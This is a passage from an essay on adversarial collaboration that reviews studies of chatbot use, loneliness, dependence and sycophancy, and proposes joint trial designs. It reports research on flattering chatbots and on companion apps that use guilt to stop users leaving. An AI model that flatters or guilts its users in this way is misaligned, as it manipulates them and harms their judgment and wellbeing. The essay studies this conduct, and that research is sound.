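| Where does the brain hold what a person is seeing? | Expected the back of the brain to be enough. Adding prefrontal data did not improve the team's readings, as predicted, but the theory did not depend on this test. | Expected the prefrontal cortex to hold it too. The type of image was detectable there, but the direction it faced mostly was not. |
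| How does the brain maintain it? | Expected activity for as long as the image was visible. The theory passed, although only 25 of 657 electrodes showed this pattern and the image's direction faded early. | Expected one burst when the image appeared and another when it vanished. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. |
| How do brain regions connect? | Expected lasting synchrony within the back of the brain. The team found only brief synchrony. | Expected brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex. The preregistered measure did not show it, but an exploratory one did. |

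The missing synchrony was the most direct challenge to IIT, but the patients had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so IIT's supporters can reasonably ask for a better test. The missing second burst is harder for workspace theorists to explain away, because the same analysis found such bursts in visual areas and the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the images appeared.

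The neutral researchers wrote the main discussion, and each camp added its own interpretation without giving up its theory. Workspace theorists have since published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later article that attributes much of the difficulty to the measurements. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen that a theorist could also keep a theory's mathematical core and change the location, because they had tested claims about where in the brain consciousness arises.

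The researchers declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. The two camps had agreed what would count as passing each test and how much each prediction mattered, but they had no formula for combining the results into a verdict. A chatbot trial that measured loneliness, dependence and delusional thinking could also end without a winner if loneliness fell and dependence rose. The two sides would need to decide beforehand whether to report one overall verdict or three separate ones.

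Supporters of the theories were also not fully separated from the data. The ARC-COGITATE consortium's history of the project, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, lists Melanie Boly as both a proponent of IIT and a principal investigator for the implanted-electrode recordings. For the fMRI and MEG data, the team refined its analysis on a third of the participants and tested the predictions on the rest. It could not do this with the electrode data because patients with implanted electrodes are rare. A critic looking for weak points would start with these two facts, though neither suggests misconduct.

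### The quarrel over whether IIT deserved a test

The consortium presented its findings publicly in June 2023. That September, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT "pseudoscience", as Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) reported. They feared that taking the theory seriously would cause harm in clinical and ethical matters. Other researchers, including some who had criticised IIT, attacked the letter as badly reasoned and feared that such accusations would harm the whole field. Supporters of IIT later argued in print that the label revealed a crisis in the dominant approach, which treats consciousness as a form of computation.

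The experiment could not settle this quarrel, because the signatories disputed IIT's standing as a science. Preregistration and neutral laboratories help people who accept that both positions deserve consideration. A campaigner who thinks no company-funded researcher can be an honest opponent will not accept a chatbot study run jointly with such a researcher, however good the design.

### Why theories survive failed predictions

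*How do scientific views change?* (Cowan, Belletier and colleagues, 2020) describes several years of joint research by three rival camps on working memory, the small amount of information that people can hold in mind while using it. Participants saw a few letters, did simple sums for ten seconds and then recalled the letters. The team adjusted the difficulty so that each person got about 80% right when doing either task alone.

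One camp attributed memory and arithmetic to separate mental systems, so it expected people to do both tasks together as well as they did each alone. The other two camps expected both tasks to suffer because both require attention. *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reported joint experiments in which memory for letters suffered but arithmetic barely did, so every camp was partly right. A further study tested people aged 18 to 81. The older people were, the more their performance suffered when they combined the tasks, as only Cowan's camp had predicted. But older people were as good as younger ones at giving priority to one task, which contradicted another of that camp's predictions.

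No camp abandoned its theory. Cowan and colleagues explain that a broad theory contains many linked assumptions, so its supporters can revise one and keep the rest. They imagine a psychologist who believes that eyewitnesses are rarely reliable and predicts accurate identifications in only the two easiest of five kinds of police line-up. If witnesses also do well in the third easiest, the psychologist can accept one more exception and still believe that eyewitnesses are usually unreliable.

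Such a revision may be reasonable. Cowan and colleagues use the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between progressive changes, which leave a theory useful in explaining old and new evidence, and degenerative ones, which only protect it from refutation. Suppose a researcher who thinks chatbots are harmful predicts that using one for half an hour a day causes loneliness, finds no effect and then proposes that the danger starts at two hours. The change is progressive if the researcher explains why and accepts a test at two hours, but degenerative if the threshold rises again after every null result.

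Bayes' rule shows why a good study can leave both sides unconvinced. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting harm if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not, and the trial finds nothing. Then:

odds of harm afterwards = odds of harm before × 0.20 / 0.95

After the null result, a proponent who was 80% sure of harm is about 46% sure, because the odds fall from 4 to 1 to 0.84 to 1. A skeptic who thought there was a 20% chance of harm now puts it at 5%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, yet they still disagree. If the proponent also thinks there was a 50% chance that the dose was too low for any harm to show, the chance of a null result despite real harm rises from 0.20 to 0.575, and the same trial lowers the proponent's confidence only to 71%. A null result is therefore much more persuasive if the proponent has accepted the dose in advance.

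This is also why Cowan and colleagues regret not setting clearer rules for predictions. The camps often had to make them in a hurry, and sometimes nobody could tell afterwards which ones were central to a theory and which were guesses that could fail without giving anyone much reason to reconsider it.

Daniel Kahneman, who advised COGITATE, thought joint studies could be valuable even if the adversaries never changed their minds, because other people might, according to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*. In the chatbot example, an undecided regulator's confidence would fall from 50% to about 17% after the null result. The adversaries' opinions are therefore a poor measure of success. It would be better to measure whether undecided researchers and officials changed their minds, but Isch and colleagues did not survey them.

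### Do expert objections rescue failed studies?

When a study fails to find an effect, experts who believe in it often blame the design. If they are usually right, their advice should change results, and a joint study should often reach a different answer from a study by one side alone. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on earlier psychology research.

A previous project repeated 100 published experiments. In 11 cases, the original researchers raised concerns about the replication design that the replicators did not resolve, and only one of those 11 replications succeeded. Ebersole and colleagues revised ten of the 11 designs and submitted them to formal expert review. Several laboratories then ran both the earlier and revised designs, with a median of about 1,280 participants for each original study.

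| Version of the experiment | Median effect size (correlation) |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| First replications | 0.11 |
| Same replication designs, repeated in several laboratories | 0.04 |
| Designs revised after expert review | 0.05 |

Expert review made almost no difference. The median original effect explained about 14% of the variance, and the median effect from the revised designs explained about 0.25%. Resolving the original researchers' concerns did not restore the effects, although those concerns had seemed a plausible reason for the failures.

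An opponent's advice may still be useful. If most of the original effects were false positives or greatly exaggerated, no design could have recovered them. Ebersole and colleagues chose studies whose earlier replications had mostly failed, so their results are little guide to what expert review does when an effect is real. In the dispute over goal setting, both laboratories' findings were sound, and comparing their methods explained the conflict. Experts' objections are more likely to matter in a case like that than when the experts are defending a single weak result.

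Reviewing a design before the data arrive is also useful even if it doesn't change the result, because experts who have approved the design will find it harder to blame it later. A harm skeptic who approved the comparator, or a proponent who approved the dose, has given up one of the easiest ways to dismiss an unwelcome finding.

### Objections to joint studies

Two sides can have equal control over a study's design without anyone thinking their positions equally likely. This responds to the objection of false balance, which is that equal control makes a weak position look as respectable as a strong one. The result can also clearly favor one side. Cowan and colleagues cite a joint test of whether moving the eyes from side to side helps people remember lists of words. Some of the researchers expected that it would, but all of them agreed afterwards that it had not in this study.

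This reply is weaker where the evidence is already overwhelming. A new joint study of whether smoking causes cancer would mainly create doubt. The chatbot dispute is better suited to a joint study because no camp has decisive randomised evidence. It also has more than two sides, since a researcher may expect chatbots both to relieve loneliness and to worsen delusions. One participant in the survey disliked the method's implication that there are "two (and only two)" sides. Cowan's three camps partly avoided this problem, because the camps that agreed about young adults were not the ones that agreed about ageing.

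A second worry is that people who volunteer to work with an opponent may be unusually moderate. Isch and colleagues suspect that researchers who doubt their own theory are especially likely to refuse, and they suggest recruiting less prominent colleagues who share the theory. Ferguson thinks the method works best between people who like each other, which raises the same problem, although the survey's participants ranged from strangers to close colleagues. Cowan and colleagues think some debates, such as the one over recovered memories of childhood abuse, may be too emotional for effective joint work.

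If a leading researcher refuses to join a joint study, a less prominent colleague can take their place, but the leader can still reject the result. The organisers could reduce this risk by publishing the protocol and, before the data arrive, inviting objections from those who refused to take part. Silence would not mean that they agreed, but readers could then discount a complaint about the dose that they raised only after the results.

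Slowness is a more serious objection for research on chatbots. COGITATE's planners first met in March 2018, and their main paper appeared in April 2025. The pandemic closed laboratories, and the paper then spent well over a year in peer review. According to McQueen and Müller, the team was still reporting its second experiment in July 2026. A chatbot study that began when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and took as long would appear in late 2029, when few people would still be using the version it tested.

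Most chatbot trials would be faster because they need questionnaires and software rather than brain scanners and surgical patients. The survey's participants also thought that arguing early saved them time in peer review and afterwards, although COGITATE's long review is a reason not to count on that. Kahneman proposed joint research as a substitute for the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder, which can take even longer and may never end. Cowan and colleagues note that after almost 50 years of experiments, psychologists still had not agreed on a theory, or even a definition, of working memory.

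Finally, opponents who must sign the same paper may agree on a bland conclusion. Cowan and colleagues admit that each of their groups would probably have argued more boldly for its own theory if it had published alone. In an earlier collaboration, Cowan and a critic, Michel Treisman, still disagreed about the results of experiments they had run together. A journal editor suggested splitting the discussion section between them. Cowan thought there was too little space for that, so they compromised on a shared text. Cowan and colleagues concede that the prospect of a prestigious publication made the compromise easier.

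Separate discussions, like those in the COGITATE paper, avoid such a compromise. Readers then have to judge between the two accounts, which is uncomfortable but more informative than wording chosen to avoid offending either side. If the arbiter was right that both sides tend to exaggerate, some of the bold claims lost to compromise were probably unjustified.

McQueen and Müller deal with blandness by requiring a concession before anything is published. In their procedure, which is for disputes that experiments cannot easily settle, a critic states the strongest version of a theory under its advocate's supervision and then raises objections to it. The collaboration succeeds only if the advocate admits that the theory needs new ideas, or the critic admits that a new and non-obvious argument has answered an objection. They developed the procedure from their own collaboration, and its record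 is too short to show how often other pairs would reach either outcome.

### When a joint study is worth the cost

A joint study makes the most sense when the sides expect different measurable results and each can name a result that would lower its confidence. Many arguments about chatbots do not meet these conditions. Researchers might agree that a contented user talks to a chatbot for three hours a day and would miss it badly, yet disagree about whether that attachment is harmful. A trial could measure the attachment, but their disagreement is about values, so McQueen and Müller's procedure would suit it better.

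The two sides should also try easier ways to settle the dispute before they run a new joint trial. If the data already exist, opponents can re-analyse them together, as Killingsworth and Kahneman did with income and happiness. If the main worry is an unfair comparator, a journal could ask an opponent to review a registered report. A new joint trial is justified when the existing studies differ in ways that re-analysis cannot correct, for example when no trial has randomised how long people use a chatbot.

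A joint study also needs an audience that is still undecided and waiting for the result. Suppose a joint trial costs $500,000 more than an ordinary one and raises the chance that a regulator will act correctly on the result from 20% to 30%. The extra money is well spent if the correct decision is worth more than $5 million ($500,000 divided by 0.10). Settling a dispute that matters only to the researchers involved would rarely be worth that much, but a correct decision about a product with 100 million users easily could be, provided that the results arrive before the regulator has to act.

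## Dividing the dispute about chatbots into testable claims

Harm proponents and harm skeptics can both cite sound evidence without contradicting each other. A proponent can point to a year-long survey in which people who turned to chatbots more often later felt lonelier. A skeptic can point to a three-week trial in which a companion chatbot made no detectable difference to loneliness. The survey describes people who chose to use chatbots more, while the trial describes people whom researchers paid to use one. Before the two sides plan a joint study, they have to work out which claim they disagree about. At least four are worth separating:

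- chatbots make the average user lonelier or less happy;
- heavier use does more damage than lighter use;
- chatbots harm vulnerable people, such as those who are already lonely, even if most users are fine;
- a particular design feature, such as flattery or a companion persona, does harm.

### The average user

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports one of the largest tests of the average effect. A randomly chosen half of a sample of French adults were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Compared with the other half, the people assigned to AI conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and they ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the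 sample as 12,365 people and reports that those assigned to the conversations still found them pleasant. In a trial of that size, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations is statistically significant, so the harm could be consistent and still small.

The three researchers' analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), sets out rival predictions. The conversations might give people support, or they might encourage rumination, the repeated going over of the same worries. They might help people engage with friends, or they might replace those friends. A joint team could borrow this format but would need to make the predictions more precise. Under the plan's rumination account, well-being would either fall or fail to improve, so a trial that found no effect could not have counted against that account. This flaw did not matter here because well-being did fall.

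A skeptic can accept the result and still doubt that AI was responsible, because participants started both talking to an AI and dwelling on personal matters every day. Two British trials suggest that the topic of conversation matters. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, some about emotional topics and the rest about politics. Those assigned to emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than the rest, by 0.06 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.11).

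In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 adults talk to a chatbot once for 20 minutes. Some received advice about their health, career or relationships, and a control group chatted about hobbies. About three-quarters of the advised group later said they had followed the advice. Receiving advice temporarily lowered well-being, but the two groups did not differ two to three weeks later. Adding a third group that wrote about the same matters in a diary could have separated the effect of AI from the effect of dwelling on problems.

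Skeptics can cite a trial in which Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. But only 155 people finished, and a trial with about 78 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The French team planned its trial to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The smaller trial would probably have missed an effect several times that size, so the two results are compatible.

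The type of chatbot may also matter. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a six-week study in which college students who used a companion app built to improve well-being became less lonely than students who received nothing. The French trial had much the same comparator but the opposite result, and its participants could choose a general tool such as ChatGPT. Students may also differ from other adults. A joint team that agrees only to test "a chatbot" still has to specify which type.

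### How the comparator decides the answer

The results of a trial with first-semester university students in Canada can support three different headlines. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 students to two weeks of texting another new student, texting a supportive chatbot named Sam, or writing a brief daily journal entry. Loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a peer and by around 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

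The same data could support three different true statements. A skeptic who compared the chatbot users' loneliness before and after could report that it fell by 2%. A neutral researcher who compared them with the journal writers would report no effect. A proponent who compared them with the peer group would report that they missed out on most of an available improvement.

| Comparator | Question | Trial | Result |
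|---|---|---|---|
| No assigned activity | What happens when people add a chatbot to ordinary life? | Fréget and colleagues | Loneliness rose |
| Word games | Does a chatbot do anything that another solitary pastime doesn't? | Guingrich and Graziano | No detectable difference in loneliness |
| A human peer | Is a chatbot as good as new human contact? | Li | The peer reduced loneliness more |
| A plainer chatbot | Does a warm persona matter? | Kirk and colleagues | No detectable difference in emotional or social health |

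The right comparator depends on the decision the result will inform. A university with money for either a chatbot or a peer-texting scheme needs Li's comparison. A regulator considering a ban on companion chatbots needs a different one, because a ban would not give users a person to talk to instead. People who lost their chatbot might call their sister, watch videos or lie awake, and researchers can find out which by having participants keep a time-use diary. The claim that chatbots displace friendship is about what people give up, so its proponents should want this diary as much as skeptics do.

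Each comparator can also be unfair in its own way. De Freitas objects that Li's peer group met briefly in person before they started texting, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The meeting would have favoured the human, as would a chatbot without memory. A joint team could easily have settled both objections by having either everyone or no one meet in person, and by giving the chatbot a memory.

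A plainer chatbot can be an unfair comparator too, because an ordinary commercial model may already flatter its users. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 with help from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. When the chatbot gave random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When it gave only examples that fitted the participant's current guess, 8.4% did. With the default chatbot, which had no instructions about which examples to give, 5.9% did. Results from a number puzzle may not carry over to loneliness, but a researcher who compares a flattering chatbot with the default version may find no difference because both flatter.

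When loneliness is measured matters almost as much as the comparator. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which De Freitas co-wrote, is the best-known evidence of benefit. Each day for a week, participants felt less lonely after a chat than before it. Loneliness also declined over the week in the control group, and the researchers suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. De Freitas describes the relief as acute rather than durable, since it did not build up across sessions. Most proponents would accept that. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better immediately after talking to a chatbot, and compared the effect to eating candy. The two camps disagree about what happens over weeks and months, so a joint study should measure loneliness at times when participants have not just finished a chat.

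### Heavier use

The MIT and OpenAI trial could not show whether heavy use causes loneliness, because participants chose how long to talk. Newer studies follow people for longer but have the same problem. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

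Folk and Dunn found that people whose social use of chatbots increased later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader and more stable scale of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Someone who believes chatbots increase isolation can cite the first result, and a skeptic can cite the second. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analyses were exploratory. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and about equal in both directions, and that other changes in people's lives could be causing both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

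Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still use it intensively a year later, and intensive use at that point was associated with lower well-being. A person one standard deviation above average in initial intensity had later well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower through this route, and initial use had no significant direct link with later well-being.

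Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the association to displacement, because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. But they measured in-person contact, chatbot use and well-being at the same follow-up. Someone whose best friend had moved away would also see fewer people, talk to characters more and feel worse. The study also lost 63% of its original sample, which adds to the uncertainty.

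*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) tried to account for such differences by matching companion users with similar people. It measured how users' language changed from the year before they first disclosed using a companion to the year after, and compared this with changes among their matches. Users expressed more loneliness and depression afterwards, but also more interest in other people, so this study too gives each side some support. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers have measured.

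Fréget and colleagues' trial offers a partial way out, because random assignment raised the number of AI conversations. A researcher can divide one group difference by another:

effect per extra day = difference in loneliness / difference in days of AI conversation

In an invented example, if the assigned group finished 0.05 standard deviations lonelier and had talked to an AI on ten more days, the estimate would be 0.005 standard deviations per extra day. This method is valid only if assignment affects loneliness solely through the conversations and every extra day does the same amount of harm. A proponent who thinks the danger starts at two hours a day would reject the second assumption.

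### Vulnerable people

Many proponents worry less about the average user than about people with few friends. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* quotes a researcher who calls AI companionship a "social snack". On this view, people with small social networks use AI companions most intensely, see even less of other people as a result and end up lonelier. A skeptic would expect the reverse, because someone without friends has little human contact for a chatbot to displace.

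No trial so far has found a vulnerable group, but the tests for one have been weak. Guingrich and Graziano divided their chatbot users into 31 vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people, using measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and current mental health conditions. The two groups did not differ in how strongly they thought the chatbot had affected their social lives. With so few people, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more. The measure also ignored direction, so a user who felt greatly helped would have received the same score as one who felt greatly harmed.

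In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger sample of 1,364 people. They found that the strength of participants' social networks did not change a flattering chatbot's effect on any primary outcome. This finding does not cover the result that attracted attention, lower satisfaction with social life, because that was not a primary outcome.

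A proper test needs vulnerable people with and without the chatbot. The extra harm is then an interaction, calculated as the chatbot's effect on vulnerable people minus its effect on everyone else. Fréget and colleagues planned such a test, dividing participants by their loneliness at the start. If the 8,000 people they expected to finish were split evenly between the two groups, they could reliably detect an extra harm of about 0.12 standard deviations, twice the smallest average effect they could detect. The effect on vulnerable people also matters on its own. If chatbots helped most people by 0.10 and harmed lonely people by 0.02, the extra harm would be 0.12, but the harm to lonely people would be negligible. The two sides should therefore set a smallest effect of interest for the vulnerable group as well as for the difference between the groups.

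They also need to agree on who is vulnerable. None of the trials in this section recruited schoolchildren, who are at the centre of the public argument. Luettgau and colleagues limited participants to one structured conversation, partly for ethical reasons, and note that the most serious concerns involve intensive use and use in a crisis. Researchers can therefore infer little about suicidal or delusional users from a null result among paid adult volunteers, and they cannot ethically assign such users to an hour a day with a flattering chatbot.

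### Flattery and companion personas

Claims about design features are the easiest of the four to test fairly, because researchers can keep participants from knowing which version of the chatbot they are using. Companies can also act on the results without withdrawing the product.

Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas over three weeks. All three versions used the same underlying model. Because that model leans towards flattery, the team added a second pass to the neutral version that removed any language praising or validating the user from the model's replies.

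Users of the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version's users, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They also became relatively more inclined to take personal problems to the AI rather than to friends and family. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three versions chose to continue with the flattering one. Proponents can cite this result as a reason not to leave the matter to consumer choice.

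Skeptics can cite the same paper. The flattered users spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no worse. The satisfaction result was exploratory, and three of the four primary outcomes showed no significant effect. The researchers had also chosen dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, because flattery would matter most there. The gap of 0.20 may have arisen because the neutral chatbot raised satisfaction, not because flattery lowered it. A comparison with the people who had no chatbot could have settled that question, but they did not take the weekly surveys that tracked satisfaction.

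Kirk and colleagues varied companion personas more precisely, by altering the model's internal activity along a single dimension. This produced five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Users could not talk the chatbot out of its assigned manner, something they can sometimes do when researchers rely on written instructions.

On 100-point scales, users of the warm versions scored about 6 points higher for sadness when conversations ended and for interest in future AI companionship. Their emotional health was the same as that of cold-version users (difference 0.00, interval −0.05 to 0.05), and their social health was similar (0.04 better, interval −0.02 to 0.10). This null result is far more informative than Guingrich and Graziano's, because the intervals exclude all but very small harms from warmth over four weeks. Because everyone in the comparison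 had a chatbot, the result does not show that either kind is harmless.

Attachment peaked at the setting halfway between the default and the warmest, and the warmest setting put some people off. A team that tested only the two extremes would have underestimated the effect. Kirk and colleagues also estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about a quarter of the way from the default to the warmest setting, so the strongest version a laboratory can build may be a poor guide to the products people use.

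### Attachment, dependence and "chatbot addiction"

Opponents can accept all the data from Kirk's trial and still disagree about whether sadness at parting from a chatbot is a symptom or part of a relationship. Kirk and colleagues treat it as a sign of "wanting", the drive to repeat an experience, which in addiction can grow even as people enjoy the experience less. De Freitas treats distress at separation as one of four normal markers of attachment, along with staying close, seeking comfort and gaining the confidence to explore the world. He argues that attachment to an AI can be beneficial, although he warns that companion apps use guilt to stop users from leaving.

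In 2025, Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues disputed whether "chatbot addiction" is a real condition. The dispute is largely about whether a person can be addicted without being harmed. Kirk and colleagues describe severe dependency as pursuing something despite harm to one's well-being or livelihood, so long hours of use and fondness for a chatbot are not enough to meet their standard. In their study, four weeks of use brought no measurable benefit and little sign of harm. Kirk and colleagues therefore think their results may fit displacement, in which chatbots crowd out healthier activities, better than addiction.

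They nevertheless classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because these people came to want the chatbot more and like it less over the month. About one more person fell into this category for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Random assignment makes this difference credible, but the category is broad because the four categories covered every participant, so even someone whose ratings barely moved could count as forming a dependency.

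Guingrich and Graziano predicted that Replika would not be more habit-forming than word games, and a month after their trial they asked participants whether they had carried on. Of the 65 people who replied in each group, 14 (22%) had continued using the chatbot after the trial, compared with 40 (62%) for the games. Skeptics can fairly say that the average person does not get hooked on a companion in three weeks. But continued use measures habit, and people can do a daily crossword for decades without harm, so the result does not show that the games were nearly three times as addictive. And if one in a hundred users became unable to stop, a group of 65 would have roughly an even chance of including none of them.

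The choice of questionnaire can create similar confusion about benefits. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) divided 467 users into five groups, from those who treated AI as a tool to those who felt intimately bonded with it. Users with closer bonds reported a much stronger sense of care and belonging, but closeness was only weakly associated with loneliness. A study that measured only care and belonging would therefore suggest a large benefit, and one that measured only loneliness would suggest little, whatever the researcher thought of chatbots.

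Even a single answer can be ambiguous. In Guingrich and Graziano's study, chatbot users reported a greater desire to connect socially than the word-game players after both one and two weeks. The scale measures whether people currently want or need company, support or someone to talk to. A skeptic could read a high score as a healthy interest in friendship, while a proponent could read it as an unmet need.

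A joint team doesn't need to agree on what addiction is if it drops the word and separately measures hours of use, failed attempts to cut down, distress during a break, and damage to sleep, work or friendships. If heavy users agreed to stop for two weeks, a researcher could see how many managed it and whether they felt better afterwards. Distress in the first few days would not distinguish addiction from attachment, because people also miss their friends. A skeptic would find it much harder to dismiss an inability to stop despite clear damage.

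### Results that would count against each side

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that is a useful model for deciding who was right. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a flattering chatbot. Three groups saw a warning label and one did not. The researchers predicted that the labels would not meaningfully reduce the chatbot's influence, and they set the smallest effect of interest at 0.15 standard deviations. The result would support their prediction if the 95% interval for a label's benefit ended below 0.15, and count against it if the interval lay entirely above zero.

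The researchers tested whether three labels affected two outcomes: users' belief that they were in the right, and their willingness to repair the conflict. None of the six effects was statistically significant. Only two of the intervals ended clearly below 0.15, one ended at about 0.15, and three ended between 0.17 and 0.20, so most of the results were undecided by the researchers' own rule. The rule can also give contradictory results, because an interval from 0.02 to 0.12 would both support the prediction and count against it. A joint team should agree in advance that such a result means a real but negligible effect.

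The table applies the same approach to chatbots. "Negligible" means within the range both sides have agreed to ignore. A result that fits neither of the last two columns leaves the claim open.

| Claim | Comparator | Outcome | Suitable design | Counts against harm proponents | Counts against harm skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots make the average user lonelier | No chatbot, and a diary about the same topics | Loneliness and life satisfaction, measured away from chats | Randomise people to the three groups | Negligible difference from both groups | More than negligible harm compared with both groups |
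| Chatbots displace human contact | A solitary pastime of equal length | Time spent with other people | Randomise the activity and collect daily time diaries | Negligible difference in contact | Less contact and more loneliness than in the pastime group |
| Heavier use does more damage | A lower daily limit | Loneliness | Randomise limits among people who already use chatbots heavily | The limit brings negligible improvement | People with the limit become less lonely |
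| Vulnerable people are at risk | Equally vulnerable people without a chatbot | Loneliness and low mood | Randomise within a group defined at the start | Negligible harm in that group | More than negligible harm in that group, even if the overall average is zero |
| Flattery damages relationships | The same model without flattery, and no chatbot | Satisfaction and time with friends and family | Randomise versions without revealing them | Negligible difference between the versions | Flattered users do worse than both other groups |
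| A companion persona does harm | The same model at several levels of warmth | Attachment and well-being | Randomise the level of warmth | Attachment rises but well-being does not fall | Well-being falls as attachment rises |
| Chatbots are addictive | A pastime that people pursue for as many hours | Failed attempts to stop, and damage to sleep, work or friendships | Ask heavy users of each to pause, starting on randomly chosen dates | Chatbot users stop as easily and report no more damage | More chatbot users fail to stop despite damage |

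## Choosing the parties and writing their agreement

Rules about which results count against harm proponents or harm skeptics work only if named people on both sides accept them before the data arrive. To get this agreement, the organiser of a joint study, perhaps a funder or a university department, can first find out what the candidates believe and who supports them, then choose the opponents and an arbiter, and finally write down what everyone has agreed.

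### Step 1: Declare and rate allegiances

Few researchers volunteer their allegiance. Maddox and Berle cite a survey by Dragioti's team, which found that researchers disclosed their allegiance in only about 3% of the therapy trials that showed signs of it. The other researchers may have said nothing simply because nobody asked them what they believed.

The organiser should ask each candidate to declare a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, such as "three months of daily use will raise loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations, and I am 80% sure that the rise will be at least 0.05". "I am concerned about AI companions" is much less useful, because almost any result is compatible with it. Candidates should also list their public statements on the subject, including testimony, newspaper articles and reports for law firms.

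People often fail to notice their own allegiance, as the forensic experts' "blind spot" suggests, so two raters should check each declaration against the candidate's earlier papers. They can look at whether the candidate invented the product or theory under test, whether the papers' introductions present one answer as obvious, and whether their conclusions favor that answer even when the data are mixed. Because the raters do this before the trial, they can't mistake enthusiasm caused by its results for prior allegiance, as reviewers of finished trials can.

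Schünemann and colleagues scored allegiance in therapy trials with the multilevel allegiance rating scale, which combines four sources of allegiance into a total from 0 to 4. Each source has a rough equivalent in a chatbot trial.

| Source of allegiance | Equivalent in a chatbot trial |
|---|---|
| Researchers who developed the treatment or helped to explain the disorder | Researchers who built the chatbot or proposed a theory of how it harms or helps |
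| Therapists | Staff who introduce participants to the chatbot or run the comparison group |
| Trainers | People who write the system prompt and brief the staff |
| Supervisors | People who monitor the conversations and correct problems |

Schünemann and colleagues measured agreement for only one pair of raters. The reliability of the two raters' average score was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reliability of a single rater's score is about 0.83, so a second rater is worth having.

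Raters can agree on a score even if the scale misses important signs of allegiance. The scale mostly records people's roles in a study, so a psychologist who has campaigned for years but never built a chatbot, proposed a theory or trained anyone could score 0. A web search could find evidence the scale misses, such as testimony, interviews and petitions. Schünemann and colleagues checked researchers' websites and other publications, although they did so to judge whether a therapy was bona fide, not to rate allegiance.

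Raters should be careful about what they infer from such material. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Prinstein (2025) argued that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act" on young people's use of chatbots, but he also told the senators that psychologists were examining benefits as well as risks. His call to act was about when to legislate, and someone can favour early legislation while remaining unsure what a trial will find. On the other side, some critics of the MIT and OpenAI trial had argued for years that fears about screens went beyond the evidence. That is a reason to ask what they expect from a chatbot trial, but raters shouldn't assume the answer.

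The organiser can then use the ratings to match the two sides in commitment as well as number. Three people who each built a chatbot have a stronger commitment to their side than three who have only read about the dangers.

### Step 2: Declare money and campaigning ties

Social media research shows how little readers learn from voluntary disclosure. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their employees. They counted a tie as disclosable if it fell within the journal's reporting period, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

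Almost half of the papers (49%) had a disclosable tie, but a reader could have identified one from the paper itself in only 20%. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

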